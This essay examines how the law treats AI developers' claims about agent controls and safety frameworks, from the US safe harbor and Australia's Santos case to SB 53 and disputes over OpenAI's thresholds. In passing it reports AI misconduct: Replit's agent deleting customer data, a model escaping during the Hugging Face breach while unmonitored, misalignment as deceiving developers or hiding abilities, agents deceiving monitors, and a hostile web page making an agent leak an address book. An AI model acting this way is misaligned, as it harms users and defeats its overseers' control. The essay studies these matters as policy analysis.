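The largest difference is that AI agents face attackers. Coal companies don't usually disguise themselves to get into ethical funds, so the size of a gap in a fund's screen roughly indicates how much coal may get through. The size of a gap in an agent's controls can be a very poor guide to how many attacks may get through. Suppose a filter covers 95% of sessions. An attacker who picks sessions at random will avoid the filter 5% of the time, but one who learns that overnight email sorting has no filter can send every attack there. Mercer's 4.6% was at least a fair measure of how far its options had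 strayed from its promise, but if a developer reported that "only 5% of sessions lack the filter", those sessions could be the route that every competent attacker uses.

The greenwashing cases are a much better guide to claims about coverage than to claims about effectiveness. ASIC could establish the gaps in Vanguard's screen from how the screen worked. A regulator could similarly check, without waiting for a failure, which of an agent's modes, tools and plans have a filter. Finding out whether the filter stops attacks requires adversarial tests, and a year without known incidents would not be enough evidence.

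Admitting a gap is also riskier for an agent developer than for a fund. Investors lose nothing when Mercer says it holds BHP shares, but attackers can use a notice that overnight email sorting has no filter to choose their target. However, skilled attackers could often find the gap by testing the agent, and customers can't avoid an unprotected mode if they don't know it is unprotected.

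## How should a planned control be described?

When a developer claims that "our agents will be fully isolated by next year", nobody can yet check whether the claim is true, because that depends on what happens after it is published. But some of the facts behind it already exist, such as whether the developer has a funded project and whether its executives believe they will meet the date. US investor law, Australian law and a new EU rule differ in which of these facts matter and who has to produce the evidence.

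None of them helps a developer that describes a plan in the present tense. In 2024 Apple's web page for the iPhone 16 put "Available Now" above AI features, some of which reached users only months later. The National Advertising Division, an industry body that reviews American advertising, advised Apple in April 2025 to change or drop the phrase.

### What the US safe harbor protects

A safe harbor is a legal rule that protects a statement from liability if it meets set conditions. Congress created one for forward-looking statements in 1995, after companies complained that shareholders sued them whenever a forecast failed and the share price fell. Congress wanted companies to publish honest forecasts "without fear of open-ended liability", as quoted in the law firm Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024). The rule, section 78u-5 of title 15 of the U.S. Code, defines forward-looking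 statements to include management's plans for products and services, so it covers a plan to isolate agents as well as a profit forecast.

In a lawsuit by an investor, the company is not liable for such a statement if any one of these conditions holds:

- The company identified the statement as forward-looking and added "meaningful cautionary statements" about important factors that could make the result materially different.
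- The statement was immaterial.
- The investor fails to prove that an executive officer made or approved the statement while actually knowing that it was false or misleading.

Since any one condition is enough to protect the company, the investor has to defeat all three. A company whose warnings are useless can still win if the investor can't prove that its executives knew the statement was false. This is hard to prove, and carelessness doesn't count as knowledge. A chief executive who announces full isolation by next year without asking a single engineer whether it is possible is reckless, but doesn't know that the statement is false.

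Courts have found the reverse case harder, in which the company gives good warnings but its executives know the forecast is false. The condition about warnings does not mention knowledge, and some appeals courts have concluded that knowledge is irrelevant if the warnings are meaningful. That reading seems to let a company lie if it adds a disclaimer, but a court can refuse to treat a misleading warning as meaningful, such as a warning that "delays are possible" when the company has already cancelled the project.

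### Who cannot use it

The safe harbor applies only to private lawsuits under the securities laws. It does not bind the SEC, the FTC or a state attorney general, and it does not protect against customers who sue under consumer law. A statement about isolation could therefore be protected in a shareholder lawsuit, but the developer could still face claims from regulators or customers for making it on a sales page.

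It also covers only companies that already file regular reports with the SEC, people who speak for them, such as their officers, and outside reviewers they hire. The U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements*, the matching section for lawsuits under the Securities Act of 1933, has the same restriction. A private start-up that sells agents therefore cannot use the safe harbor, though Alphabet, Google's parent company, can. A company can also lose the safe harbor for three years if a court or the SEC orders it to stop violating the antifraud rules.

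The safe harbor also excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering, in which a company first sells its shares to the public. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. If its offering documents had promised that its agents would be fully isolated by the following year, the safe harbor would not have protected that promise. It could protect the same promise in a later annual report. The statute does not define when a statement stops being "in connection with" an offering, so it is less clear whether a promise made a week after the first day of trading would be protected.

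Despite the exclusion, a company making a public offering can still use "bespeaks caution", a similar defence that judges developed before 1995, which holds that specific warnings can stop a forecast from misleading investors. But under *Omnicare*, a 2015 Supreme Court decision, an opinion in offering documents can mislead if the company leaves out facts that undercut the basis investors would assume it had for that opinion. A company that promised isolation in its offering without consulting any engineers could therefore face a claim even if its executives were sincere.

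The SEC could extend the safe harbor to public offerings by rule, without waiting for Congress, but its recent ideas have concerned other matters. Its May 2026 proposal would protect more of a company's ordinary communications around the time of an offering, according to the law firm Croke Fairchild's *SEC Proposed Reforms to Registered Offerings and Filer Status Framework* (2026). That part of the proposal concerns when a company may speak, not whether it is liable for a forecast. In February the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, suggested a safe harbor for companies that don't report how highly publicised events affect them, as Corso (2026) reported in *SEC's Atkins Floats Litigation 'Safe Harbor' For Public Cos*. That might help a developer that stayed silent about a well-known industry-wide breach, but it has little to do with promises.

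### Boilerplate warnings

Lawyers use "boilerplate" to mean standard text that a company copies from one document to the next. An AI developer could write "our safety measures may not work as intended" under every announcement. The sentence would be true but wouldn't help an investor judge any particular plan.

In *Asher v. Baxter* (2004), a federal appeals court in Chicago refused to dismiss a case over warnings of this type. Baxter, a maker of medical products, had forecast strong growth for 2002 and fell short. Investors alleged that it already knew of several problems, including a sterility failure that had forced it to destroy batches of a major product. Baxter's warnings mentioned none of these problems and had stayed the same while its risks changed. The court required Baxter to warn of the main risks it faced at the time, not to predict what would go wrong. Investors could not identify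 those risks without seeing Baxter's internal documents.

Some lawyers feared that this reasoning would make the safe harbor useless, because a company would have to hand over its documents before a judge could decide whether its warnings were good enough. A 2007 article from the law firm Paul Weiss reports that this had not happened, though its author had predicted that it wouldn't and the firm defends companies in such cases.

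A company may avoid liability for a wrong forecast even if its warning to investors was poor, as *Slayton v. American Express* (2010) shows. In early 2001, American Express lost $182 million on risky bonds and similar investments. In May it told investors that it expected losses for the rest of the year to be substantially lower. In July it announced a charge of $826 million. The appeals court in New York found the company's warning close to boilerplate, since it amounted to saying that losses might follow if the investments got worse. American Express still won, because the investors had not alleged enough facts to show that its executives knew the forecast was false.

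A developer that reads both cases will see some reason to write specific warnings, since they can end a lawsuit early. But it will also see that it may win without such warnings if its executives avoid learning too much.

### Sentences that mix a plan with a fact

Safety announcements often combine a plan with a claim about the present. For example, "We have isolated most of our agents and will finish by June" makes a factual claim about today and a forecast about June. *In re Quality Systems* (2017) concerned a medical-records software company that had supported its growth forecast with statements about its current sales prospects. Investors alleged that those prospects were already getting worse. The federal appeals court in San Francisco held that the safe harbor does not protect the factual part of a mixed statement. It added that if the factual part is false, almost no warning can protect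 the forecast that depends on it unless the warning admits the falsehood.

This rule applies to many promises about agent controls, because "on track", "rolling out" and "in final testing" are claims about the present. After Replit's agent deleted a customer's data, Replit's chief executive said the company was rolling out separate databases and working on a planning mode. An investor could have checked both statements on the day they were made.

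### Australia's reasonable-grounds rule

Australian courts, by contrast, presume that a speaker had no reasonable grounds for a statement about the future unless they see evidence of such grounds. They treat a statement made without reasonable grounds as misleading. The Federal Court of Australia's *Australasian Centre for Corporate Responsibility v Santos Limited* (2026) explains that the presumption exists because the people who hear a promise would find it very difficult to prove that the speaker had no basis for it.

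Reasonable grounds are facts the speaker had at the time that would lead a reasonable person to make the statement. A developer that promised isolation without any basis has misled its customers, even if it was sincere and finishes on time. A careful planning process helps to show that the grounds were reasonable but does not prove it.

The judgment describes the speaker's duty as bringing evidence of reasonable grounds. Once the speaker has done so, the automatic presumption no longer applies and the court decides whether the grounds were good enough. This is a slightly lighter duty than the one in Ashurst's *Federal Court sets the standard for corporate climate commitments*, which summarises the rule as requiring the speaker to prove reasonable grounds.

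Santos, an Australian gas producer, announced in December 2020 that it would cut emissions from its operations and purchased energy by 26–30% by 2030 and reach net zero by 2040. The Australasian Centre for Corporate Responsibility (ACCR), a non-profit that owned Santos shares, sued in 2021, arguing that parts of the plan were speculation. In February 2026, Justice Markovic dismissed the whole case and ordered ACCR to pay Santos' costs.

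Santos first argued that it had made no claim about the future, because its target and strategy were at most a present intention. The judge disagreed, because Santos had used phrases such as "ambitious roadmap to net-zero emissions by 2040" to tell investors where it expected its emissions to be. A developer is therefore unlikely to avoid the Australian rule by calling full isolation a "target". The argument made little practical difference to Santos, because it accepted that it had implied reasonable grounds for its targets.

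Santos gave the court evidence that it had worked on its strategy since 2016, set up a team for low-emission projects in 2017, and published climate reports every year from 2018. Professor Collis, an expert on corporate strategy, testified that any target so far ahead depends on technologies, prices and laws that a company can't control. The judge accepted that such a target does not need to rest only on facts that anyone can verify today. Collis agreed in cross-examination that a company still has to test its assumptions, however long the plan.

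A Santos engineer estimated how much the company could save by burning hydrogen instead of gas, but she left out the emissions from making the hydrogen. The chief executive still called the company's plan "realistic" and "doable". Ashurst explains that the judge took such words to mean that Santos could reach net zero, not as a promise that it would. The judge also found signs of uncertainty in the roadmap, which described some activities as "potential" and used lighter colours for later years.

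She read "zero-emissions hydrogen" just as generously. Mr Snow, one of the experts whose evidence she preferred, had co-written a 2021 article that called hydrogen made from gas "low emissions, not zero emissions", even when the producer captures the carbon. The judge found that the industry had no settled meaning for "zero emissions", and she thought a reasonable reader of Santos' reports would have understood that Santos meant to capture most of the carbon and offset the rest.

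ACCR objects that the Santos judgment sets the standard "well below market and investor expectations" and leaves investors to work out the assumptions behind a claim. The objection is reasonable, since an investor has to look very closely at a chart to learn from its shading that a company is unsure. ACCR appealed in March, as Williamson (2026) reported in *ACCR appeals Federal Court's Santos decision*, so the judgment may not be final.

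### Why "fully isolated" would get less leeway than net zero

An agent developer would have a weaker case than Santos for the same generous treatment, although "isolated" has no settled meaning either. Santos gave itself 20 years, and *Santos successfully defends ACCR greenwashing allegations*, from the Australian Institute of Company Directors, quotes the judge's view that a reasonable reader would expect the path to change over such a period. A buyer who hears "by next year" would expect the developer to know already how it will do the work. "Will be" is also firmer than "target". Santos was writing for investors, while a shopkeeper who reads a sales page is unlikely to know that engineers use "isolated" loosely.

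As a fallback, Santos could also buy carbon credits if its projects fell short. One of its executives understood these to cost about A$5–10 a tonne in 2020, so making up a shortfall of two million tonnes would have cost A$10–20 million. A developer that misses its date can't buy credits to offset an agent's internet access, but it can plan a different fallback, such as switching off that access until the sandbox works. A court would probably find "fully isolated by next year" more reasonable if the developer had already decided on this fallback.

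### The EU's demand for a public plan

In the EU, Directive 2024/825 requires a company that makes a claim about its future environmental performance to support it with clear, objective and verifiable commitments in a public, detailed and realistic plan. The plan must include measurable targets, deadlines and an allocation of the necessary resources, such as money and technology. An independent expert must check the plan regularly, and the findings must be available to consumers. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/825* (2024) gives 27 March 2026 as the deadline for turning the directive into national law.

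The EU's blacklist bans generic green claims and home-made labels, but it does not include this rule, so an authority has to judge each case, including whether the claim was likely to affect a consumer's decision to buy. But a company with no public plan has a weak case, even if it has an excellent confidential one.

The rule covers only environmental claims. A promise to isolate agents falls under the EU's general ban on misleading consumers, which doesn't require a plan or an expert. National courts and authorities can still ask a company for evidence of its factual claims, and can treat a claim as inaccurate if the evidence is missing or too weak. When a developer promises a control, those claims would include the implied one that it is working on the control.

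The EU rule is also too new for anyone to know how detailed a "realistic" plan has to be, or how often companies will hire experts who are formally independent but want to be hired again.

### New York's settlement with JBS

The US safe harbor does not apply to consumer cases, and American regulators can challenge promises about the future. The meat company JBS advertised that it would reach net zero by 2040. In 2023 the National Advertising Division advised it to stop making the claim, because the advertising implied that JBS had a plan under way when it was still at an early, exploratory stage. New York's attorney general sued the company's American arm in February 2024 under state consumer-protection law, alleging that it had no workable plan and intended to increase production.

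In a November 2025 settlement, JBS agreed to pay $1.1 million for climate-friendly farming in New York, describe net zero by 2040 as a goal instead of a pledge, and report to the attorney general every year for three years. Because JBS settled, the case does not establish how much planning a company needs before it makes such a promise.

The case does show that a US company that makes a promise to the public can face the Australian question of whether it had any basis for that promise. Changing the wording is a weaker remedy than the reporting. "Our goal is to isolate all our agents by next year" is harder to challenge than "our agents will be isolated", but a buyer who reads it still can't tell whether anyone is working on it.

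### One promise under three rules

Suppose a developer publishes "our agents will be fully isolated by next year" and misses the date.

In the United States, a shareholder who sues a listed developer must show that its warnings were inadequate, that the promise was material, and that an executive knew it was false. The shareholder may have to prove much of this without the developer's emails, because a judge must halt most evidence-gathering while deciding a request for summary judgment based on the safe harbor.

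In Australia, the developer has to provide evidence of what it knew when it made the promise, such as a budget, a list of the connections it had to close, and an engineer's estimate of the time required. The challenger can then argue that this was not enough.

If the EU rule covered agents, the developer would have to point to its published plan and an independent expert's latest findings. The challenger would only need to show that either was missing or inadequate, and that the promise was likely to influence buyers.

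The table gives the likely result for four developers that publish the same sentence.

| What is true on the day of publication | US shareholder suit, listed company | Australia | EU rule, if it covered agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funded project, working prototype, public plan with independent checks | Protected | Not misleading | Allowed |
| The same project, but the plan is confidential | Protected | Not misleading, if the developer shows the court its plan | Breach |
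| No project, but executives sincerely think the engineers will manage | Protected | Misleading | Breach |
| Executives have already cancelled the project | Probably not protected | Misleading | Breach |

The important row in the table covers executives who sincerely believe in a project that doesn't exist. Few companies announce a control they have already cancelled. It is much easier to imagine a chief executive who is asked about safety on stage, names a date, and tells the engineers afterwards. Only the US safe harbor protects that promise, and it does so even if the company's warnings are worthless.

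The rules also differ on what happens after the developer publishes its promise. Suppose it cancels the project in March but leaves the sentence on its website until December. The safe harbor imposes no duty to update a forward-looking statement. The Federal Court of Australia notes that a speaker's later conduct may show that it no longer has reasonable grounds for maintaining a claim, so leaving the sentence online could become a problem. Under the EU rule, an expert would have to report at the next check that the project had stopped.

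### Honest plans and empty promises

Congress wanted companies to publish more forecasts, and they seem to have done so. *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information by High Technology Firms* (Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson, 2001) compared the forecasts of 523 hardware, software and drug companies before and after the 1995 law. More companies issued forecasts, and the average number of forecasts rose, with no clear sign that they became less accurate. The comparison can't fully separate the effect of the law from that of the technology boom at the time.

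This is evidence that a safe harbor can encourage disclosure without encouraging baseless claims, but it concerns forecasts of sales and profits. A company that forecasts its profits publishes an audited result within a year, and investors remember which companies were wrong. A developer that promises isolation may never publish a comparable result, and its customers may be unable to check the promise themselves. Developers making safety promises therefore face much less of the pressure that kept those forecasts accurate.

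Research on warnings is less favorable to the safe harbor. *Carrot or Stick?* (Nelson and Pritchard, 2016) studied the risks that companies described in their annual reports. Before the SEC made these descriptions compulsory in 2005, companies more likely to face lawsuits described more risks, revised the text more from year to year and wrote it more readably. The gap then narrowed because the other companies improved. Companies seem to write useful warnings when they fear a lawsuit or a regulator requires them, and neither reason applies to a private developer that few investors could sue.

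The US safe harbor thus protects careless optimists almost as much as honest planners. For agent controls, its condition about warnings is worth copying, but not its protection for anyone who didn't actually know their statement was false. An investor can survive a few bad forecasts by spreading money over many companies. A business that connects an agent to its customer records because isolation is planned for next year may have only one set of records, and so no way to spread the risk.

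Australia's rule gives developers a better incentive because it rewards them for planning a control before they announce it. But the evidence of that planning can stay private until somebody sues. ACCR spent more than four years on its case, lost, and has to pay the other side's costs. Few customers of an agent developer would take that risk to find out whether a sandbox project existed.

The EU rule avoids this problem by making the plan public from the start. It would protect buyers best but also cost the most, and a developer with five employees may not be able to pay an expert to check its plan. Attackers could also use a detailed public plan for isolation to learn which routes are still open. The developer could publish the deadline, the budget and the expert's conclusions while keeping the technical details confidential. Buyers would still get most of the benefit, since they mainly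 need to know whether the work is funded and on schedule.

### Writing the sentence

"Our agents will be fully isolated by next year" is a poor description of a planned control, even if the developer has an excellent plan. It doesn't specify what the agents will be isolated from. Full isolation is probably impossible for a browser agent, which has to reach websites. "By next year" could mean 1 January or 31 December. The worst omission is what protects customers today.

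A developer could instead write:

> Today our agents can connect to any website. We are building a control that blocks any connection the customer has not approved, and we plan to switch it on for every subscription plan by 30 June 2027. Four engineers are working on it, and a prototype runs in our own offices. It does not yet work with our browser tool, which may delay us. If it is not ready by 30 June, we will turn off internet access by default until it is.

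The statements about today, the engineers and the prototype are present facts, so the developer needs evidence for each before publishing. The browser tool is the kind of specific risk that Baxter's warnings lacked. The developer has reasonable grounds for the date because the fallback can protect customers by then even if the engineering runs late. Under an equivalent of the EU rule, the developer would still need an outside expert. The developer should also date the paragraph and correct it when the plan changes, even though the safe harbor would not require this.

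Anthropic described a planned control honestly but minimally when it wrote about auto mode for enterprise customers, "we plan to make it the default". The sentence itself didn't include a date or mention any obstacle that would help readers judge the plan.

A buyer who needs isolation by June should not rely on even the better paragraph. All three legal rules concern whether the developer was entitled to make the promise, and none obliges it to finish the work. The buyer would need a contract that names the control and the date, with a refund or a right to leave if the developer misses the date.

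## Do published safety frameworks bind the developers who write them?

Developers of the most capable AI models publish many of their planned safeguards in safety frameworks, which also state the risks they test for. Sixteen companies pledged at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish one, according to Maginative's *Anthropic backs California’s New AI safety Bill, SB 53*. Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework. These frameworks began as voluntary documents, but since January 2026 a California law has required large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Developers decide what their frameworks promise and can change them later.

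Frameworks usually rely on thresholds. The developer tests whether a new model has a dangerous ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and adds stronger safeguards if it does.

### Four kinds of sentence

A commitment states what the developer will do. A conditional commitment applies only after some event, such as a model crossing a threshold. A goal states what the developer hopes to achieve, and a description of practice states what it does now.

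The examples below come from the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July and from two OpenAI documents, the *Preparedness Framework* and *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. *Towards safety cases* is a September statement about rules OpenAI was still writing. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument about risk, like those the aviation and nuclear industries use.

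| Kind of sentence | Example | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Anthropic: "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months" | Six months without a report |
| Conditional commitment | OpenAI: "We do not deploy models that reach a High capability threshold until" it has sufficiently minimised the risks | Releasing such a model without adequate safeguards |
| Goal | OpenAI: safety cases are "an aspirational north star we are building towards" | Almost nothing, unless OpenAI isn't working on them |
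| Description of practice | OpenAI: a Safety Advisory Group of its leaders oversees the framework | The group doesn't exist or doesn't do this |

A sentence's grammar doesn't reliably show whether it describes a practice, makes a commitment or sets a goal. OpenAI's "do not deploy" is in the present tense, so it looks like a description of practice, but it also tells readers what OpenAI will do with its next model. For when its models can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up, Anthropic's policy uses "we will" for a plan to log all critical AI development work and have AI check the logs. That sounds like a firm promise of complete monitoring, but *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, interprets it as a commitment to pursue the goals in a separate roadmap. Anthropic calls those goals "not hard commitments".

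A developer's stated goal can also become a claim about what it has done. OpenAI described safety cases as a goal in September, but in *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, the company reports that it has introduced them. Readers can now ask to see one and judge whether it comes close to the standard in aviation.

Anyone can check whether Anthropic publishes its reports on schedule, as it has committed to do. It is much harder to check whether OpenAI has "sufficiently minimized" a risk, because OpenAI makes that judgment itself. Its Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and its leadership can accept or reject the advice. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) reached the conclusion in their title through an affordance analysis, a method for working out what a document requires, encourages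 or merely allows. Their conclusion is about OpenAI's wording, not its conduct, since a developer can do more than its framework guarantees.

### When a model reached OpenAI's highest threshold

OpenAI's conduct became easier to judge in August 2026, when the company concluded that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model had reached the threshold.

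The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards during the development of any model that met a certain condition, but it didn't specify them. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had pointed out this gap. So when the condition was met, OpenAI still had to work out what it had committed to do.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training for about two weeks and put its largest training run on hold. OpenAI also made new monitoring mandatory for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its most capable models, which adds roughly 20% to the computing power required. The Hugging Face break-in had happened only weeks earlier, so it is hard to tell how much of this OpenAI did because of its framework.

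On the same day, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework because the framework no longer suited the systems it was building. OpenAI had recently described the framework as "a guide for identifying progress in capability" and planning a response. A company can reasonably revise a guide when circumstances change, but outsiders who treat it as a fixed limit may be disappointed.

The break-in also showed that a promise to add safeguards when a model becomes dangerous works only if the developer notices the danger in time. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that monitoring was not running on the model that escaped because the company had underestimated what it could do.

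### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

Anthropic's policy used to contain a simpler promise, which Anthropic described in the May 2025 version as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also introduced the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals against which Anthropic grades its own progress.

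In its current policy, Anthropic's own plan for addressing novel biological and chemical weapons differs greatly from what it recommends for all developers. It recommends that any developer whose model could replace scarce weapons experts make a strong argument that attackers won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require security that can resist well-funded attackers. Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more potential uses, and to send policymakers recommendations on detecting such threats early.

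Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research:

- It has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
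- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then delay as needed to match their precautions.

Neither promise applies in a close race with one careless competitor, when a developer is under the most pressure to skimp on safety. Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development. Its policy still allows it to pause in that situation.

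Supporters can argue that the new policy is more candid. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the rewrite accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it was "binding ourselves to the mast" and would pause unilaterally. If Anthropic would not have paused alone, the old promise was an overstated safety claim. The new policy also requires Anthropic to report missed goals and any changes to safeguards it has described. In April, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had met two roadmap goals by launching security research projects and completing an internal report on its data-retention policies. Both goals were about starting or finishing work, so meeting them is little evidence of how well any safeguard performs.

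Critics can answer that the old promise gave outsiders a clearer test, which was whether Anthropic had trained a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. Now outsiders also need to know what evidence Anthropic had about its rivals, and Anthropic expects that it often won't have enough evidence to tell whether the conditions apply. By its own account, the situation that worried it had "not yet arisen", so it withdrew the promise before keeping it required a major sacrifice. It has issued four more versions of its framework since February, although most of the changes were small.

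The revision weakened Anthropic's promise but made the policy more accurate. Readers deciding whether to rely on the policy are better off with the revised version, because the old promise would probably have failed when it was most needed. But the correction came more than two years after the first version, and in the meantime people may have chosen a supplier or an employer based on what they thought Anthropic had promised.

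### What Anthropic found when it checked itself

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed its policy in the first year and reported four lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late. It had replaced some of the specified tests of autonomy without updating the policy, though it considered the policy ambiguous on whether an update was required. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best. In one area, the tests were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy called for.

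Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. The incomplete tests were potentially more serious than the late ones, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe, and the safeguards that depend on the result then never take effect. Anthropic dealt with the missed deadline partly by extending the interval between tests from three months to six, and it replaced the fixed margin with a looser requirement because it couldn't measure the margin reliably. A developer can improve its compliance record by making its rules easier to follow, so readers would need to consider any later claim of full compliance alongside the rule changes.

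This account came from the company itself and covered procedures, not whether the safeguards worked. Anthropic now promises that a third party will check about once a year whether it followed the policy's main procedures.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature turned part of this voluntary system into law with the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53. The act applies to companies that train the most computationally demanding models, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. According to the law firm ZwillGen, they must also review the framework every year and, if they materially change it, publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

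A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements. For large developers, the ban covers claims about catastrophic risk, how they manage it and whether they follow their framework, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

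A statement must meet both conditions to qualify for the exception, so unlike the safe harbor for investors' lawsuits, the exception doesn't protect a speaker who is sincere but careless. It also covers only statements, so a developer that fails to follow its framework breaks the law even if it believes it has complied.

The penalties are small for companies with the full set of duties. The California attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest of these companies. The Legislature cut the maximum from $10 million while considering the bill. Developers may worry more about bad publicity or whistleblowers protected by the law.

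A developer can also keep its legal duties and its public promises in separate documents, so readers need to check which document a statement is in before relying on it. Anthropic publishes a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other regulations, and calls the Responsible Scaling Policy its "voluntary safety policy". Missing a roadmap goal would therefore probably not break the duty to comply, though a false statement about catastrophic risk in either document could still break the ban on misleading statements. OpenAI also separates its *Frontier Governance Framework*, whose headings use legal terms such as "critical safety incident", from its Preparedness Framework.

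### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, weeks after California's SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating it. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the company's first to reach the "High" threshold for cybersecurity. Nolan (2026) describes both sides of the dispute in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

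The Midas Project argued that reaching this threshold required OpenAI to add safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Such a model might deceive its developer, sabotage safety research or hide its abilities. OpenAI apparently released the model without those safeguards.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In the safety report published with the model, OpenAI said the extra safeguards were needed only when high cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had concluded from indirect tests and expert judgment that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy.

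OpenAI's claim of ambiguity has some independent support. AI Lab Watch had no part in the dispute when it summarised the 2025 framework, and it wrote that high cyber ability would "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards when OpenAI used a model widely inside the company. AI Lab Watch was therefore unsure, though "probably" also suggests that the Midas Project's reading was the more natural one. But Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

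If OpenAI is right about the wording, its framework let it omit a safeguard because a model seemed to lack an ability that OpenAI could not measure well. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* listed long-range autonomy among the abilities for which OpenAI was still developing tests, and in February the company still had no definitive test for it. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. A more cautious rule would require the safeguard until the developer could rule the ability out.

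SB 53 does not specify whose interpretation of an ambiguous framework prevails. If California courts held developers to every reasonable interpretation, as the FTC does with sellers, developers would have a reason to write clearly. If the courts instead accepted any interpretation a developer held in good faith, developers would be safer writing vaguely.

The dispute remains unresolved. In February, California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation. His November lawsuit against OpenAI relied on laws other than SB 53. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation embarrassing because SB 53 demands so little. He said a company only has to adopt a plan of its choice, communicate honestly about it and not violate it.

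### New York, the EU and Washington

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follows California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amend it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that the amendments adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%.

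New York's main addition is a regulator. The state's Department of Financial Services will have broad power to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department might use that power to require developers to label which sentences in a framework are commitments and which are goals, though nothing suggests it plans to.

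The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, whatever they have promised. Developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. METR (2025) has published an example framework based mainly on the code's safety chapter. A company that refuses to sign the code has the same duty and must show that it complies in some other way.

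| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 |
| Source of the main duty | The developer's own framework | The developer's own framework | The AI Act itself |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general and financial regulator | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

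The American laws may not last. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome" national standard, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law, but Congress can override one. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June House draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, that would override state laws for three years. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported in September that a Senate draft would also override state laws, but would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models.

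In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects state laws to keep differing after November's midterm elections but thinks a federal standard is possible. If Congress overrode SB 53 and RAISE without replacing them, frameworks would become voluntary again in California and New York, although a false statement in a framework could still violate general consumer-protection law.

### Agent controls outside these laws

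The framework duties in SB 53 and RAISE concern catastrophic risk, so they don't cover most of the controls that an agent's buyer deals with. The table shows the likely legal position under SB 53 when a large developer's control fails or the developer's claim is false.

| Event | Does SB 53 cover it? |
|---|---|
| An agent buys a laptop without asking | No |
| An agent deletes one company's customer records during a code freeze | No |
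| A hostile web page makes an agent send out a user's address book | No |
| A sales page advertises a sandbox that is off by default | No, unless the claim concerns catastrophic risk |
| Agents in a laboratory deceive the monitors and break out | Possibly |
| A developer falsely states that it monitors its strongest models as its framework requires | Yes |

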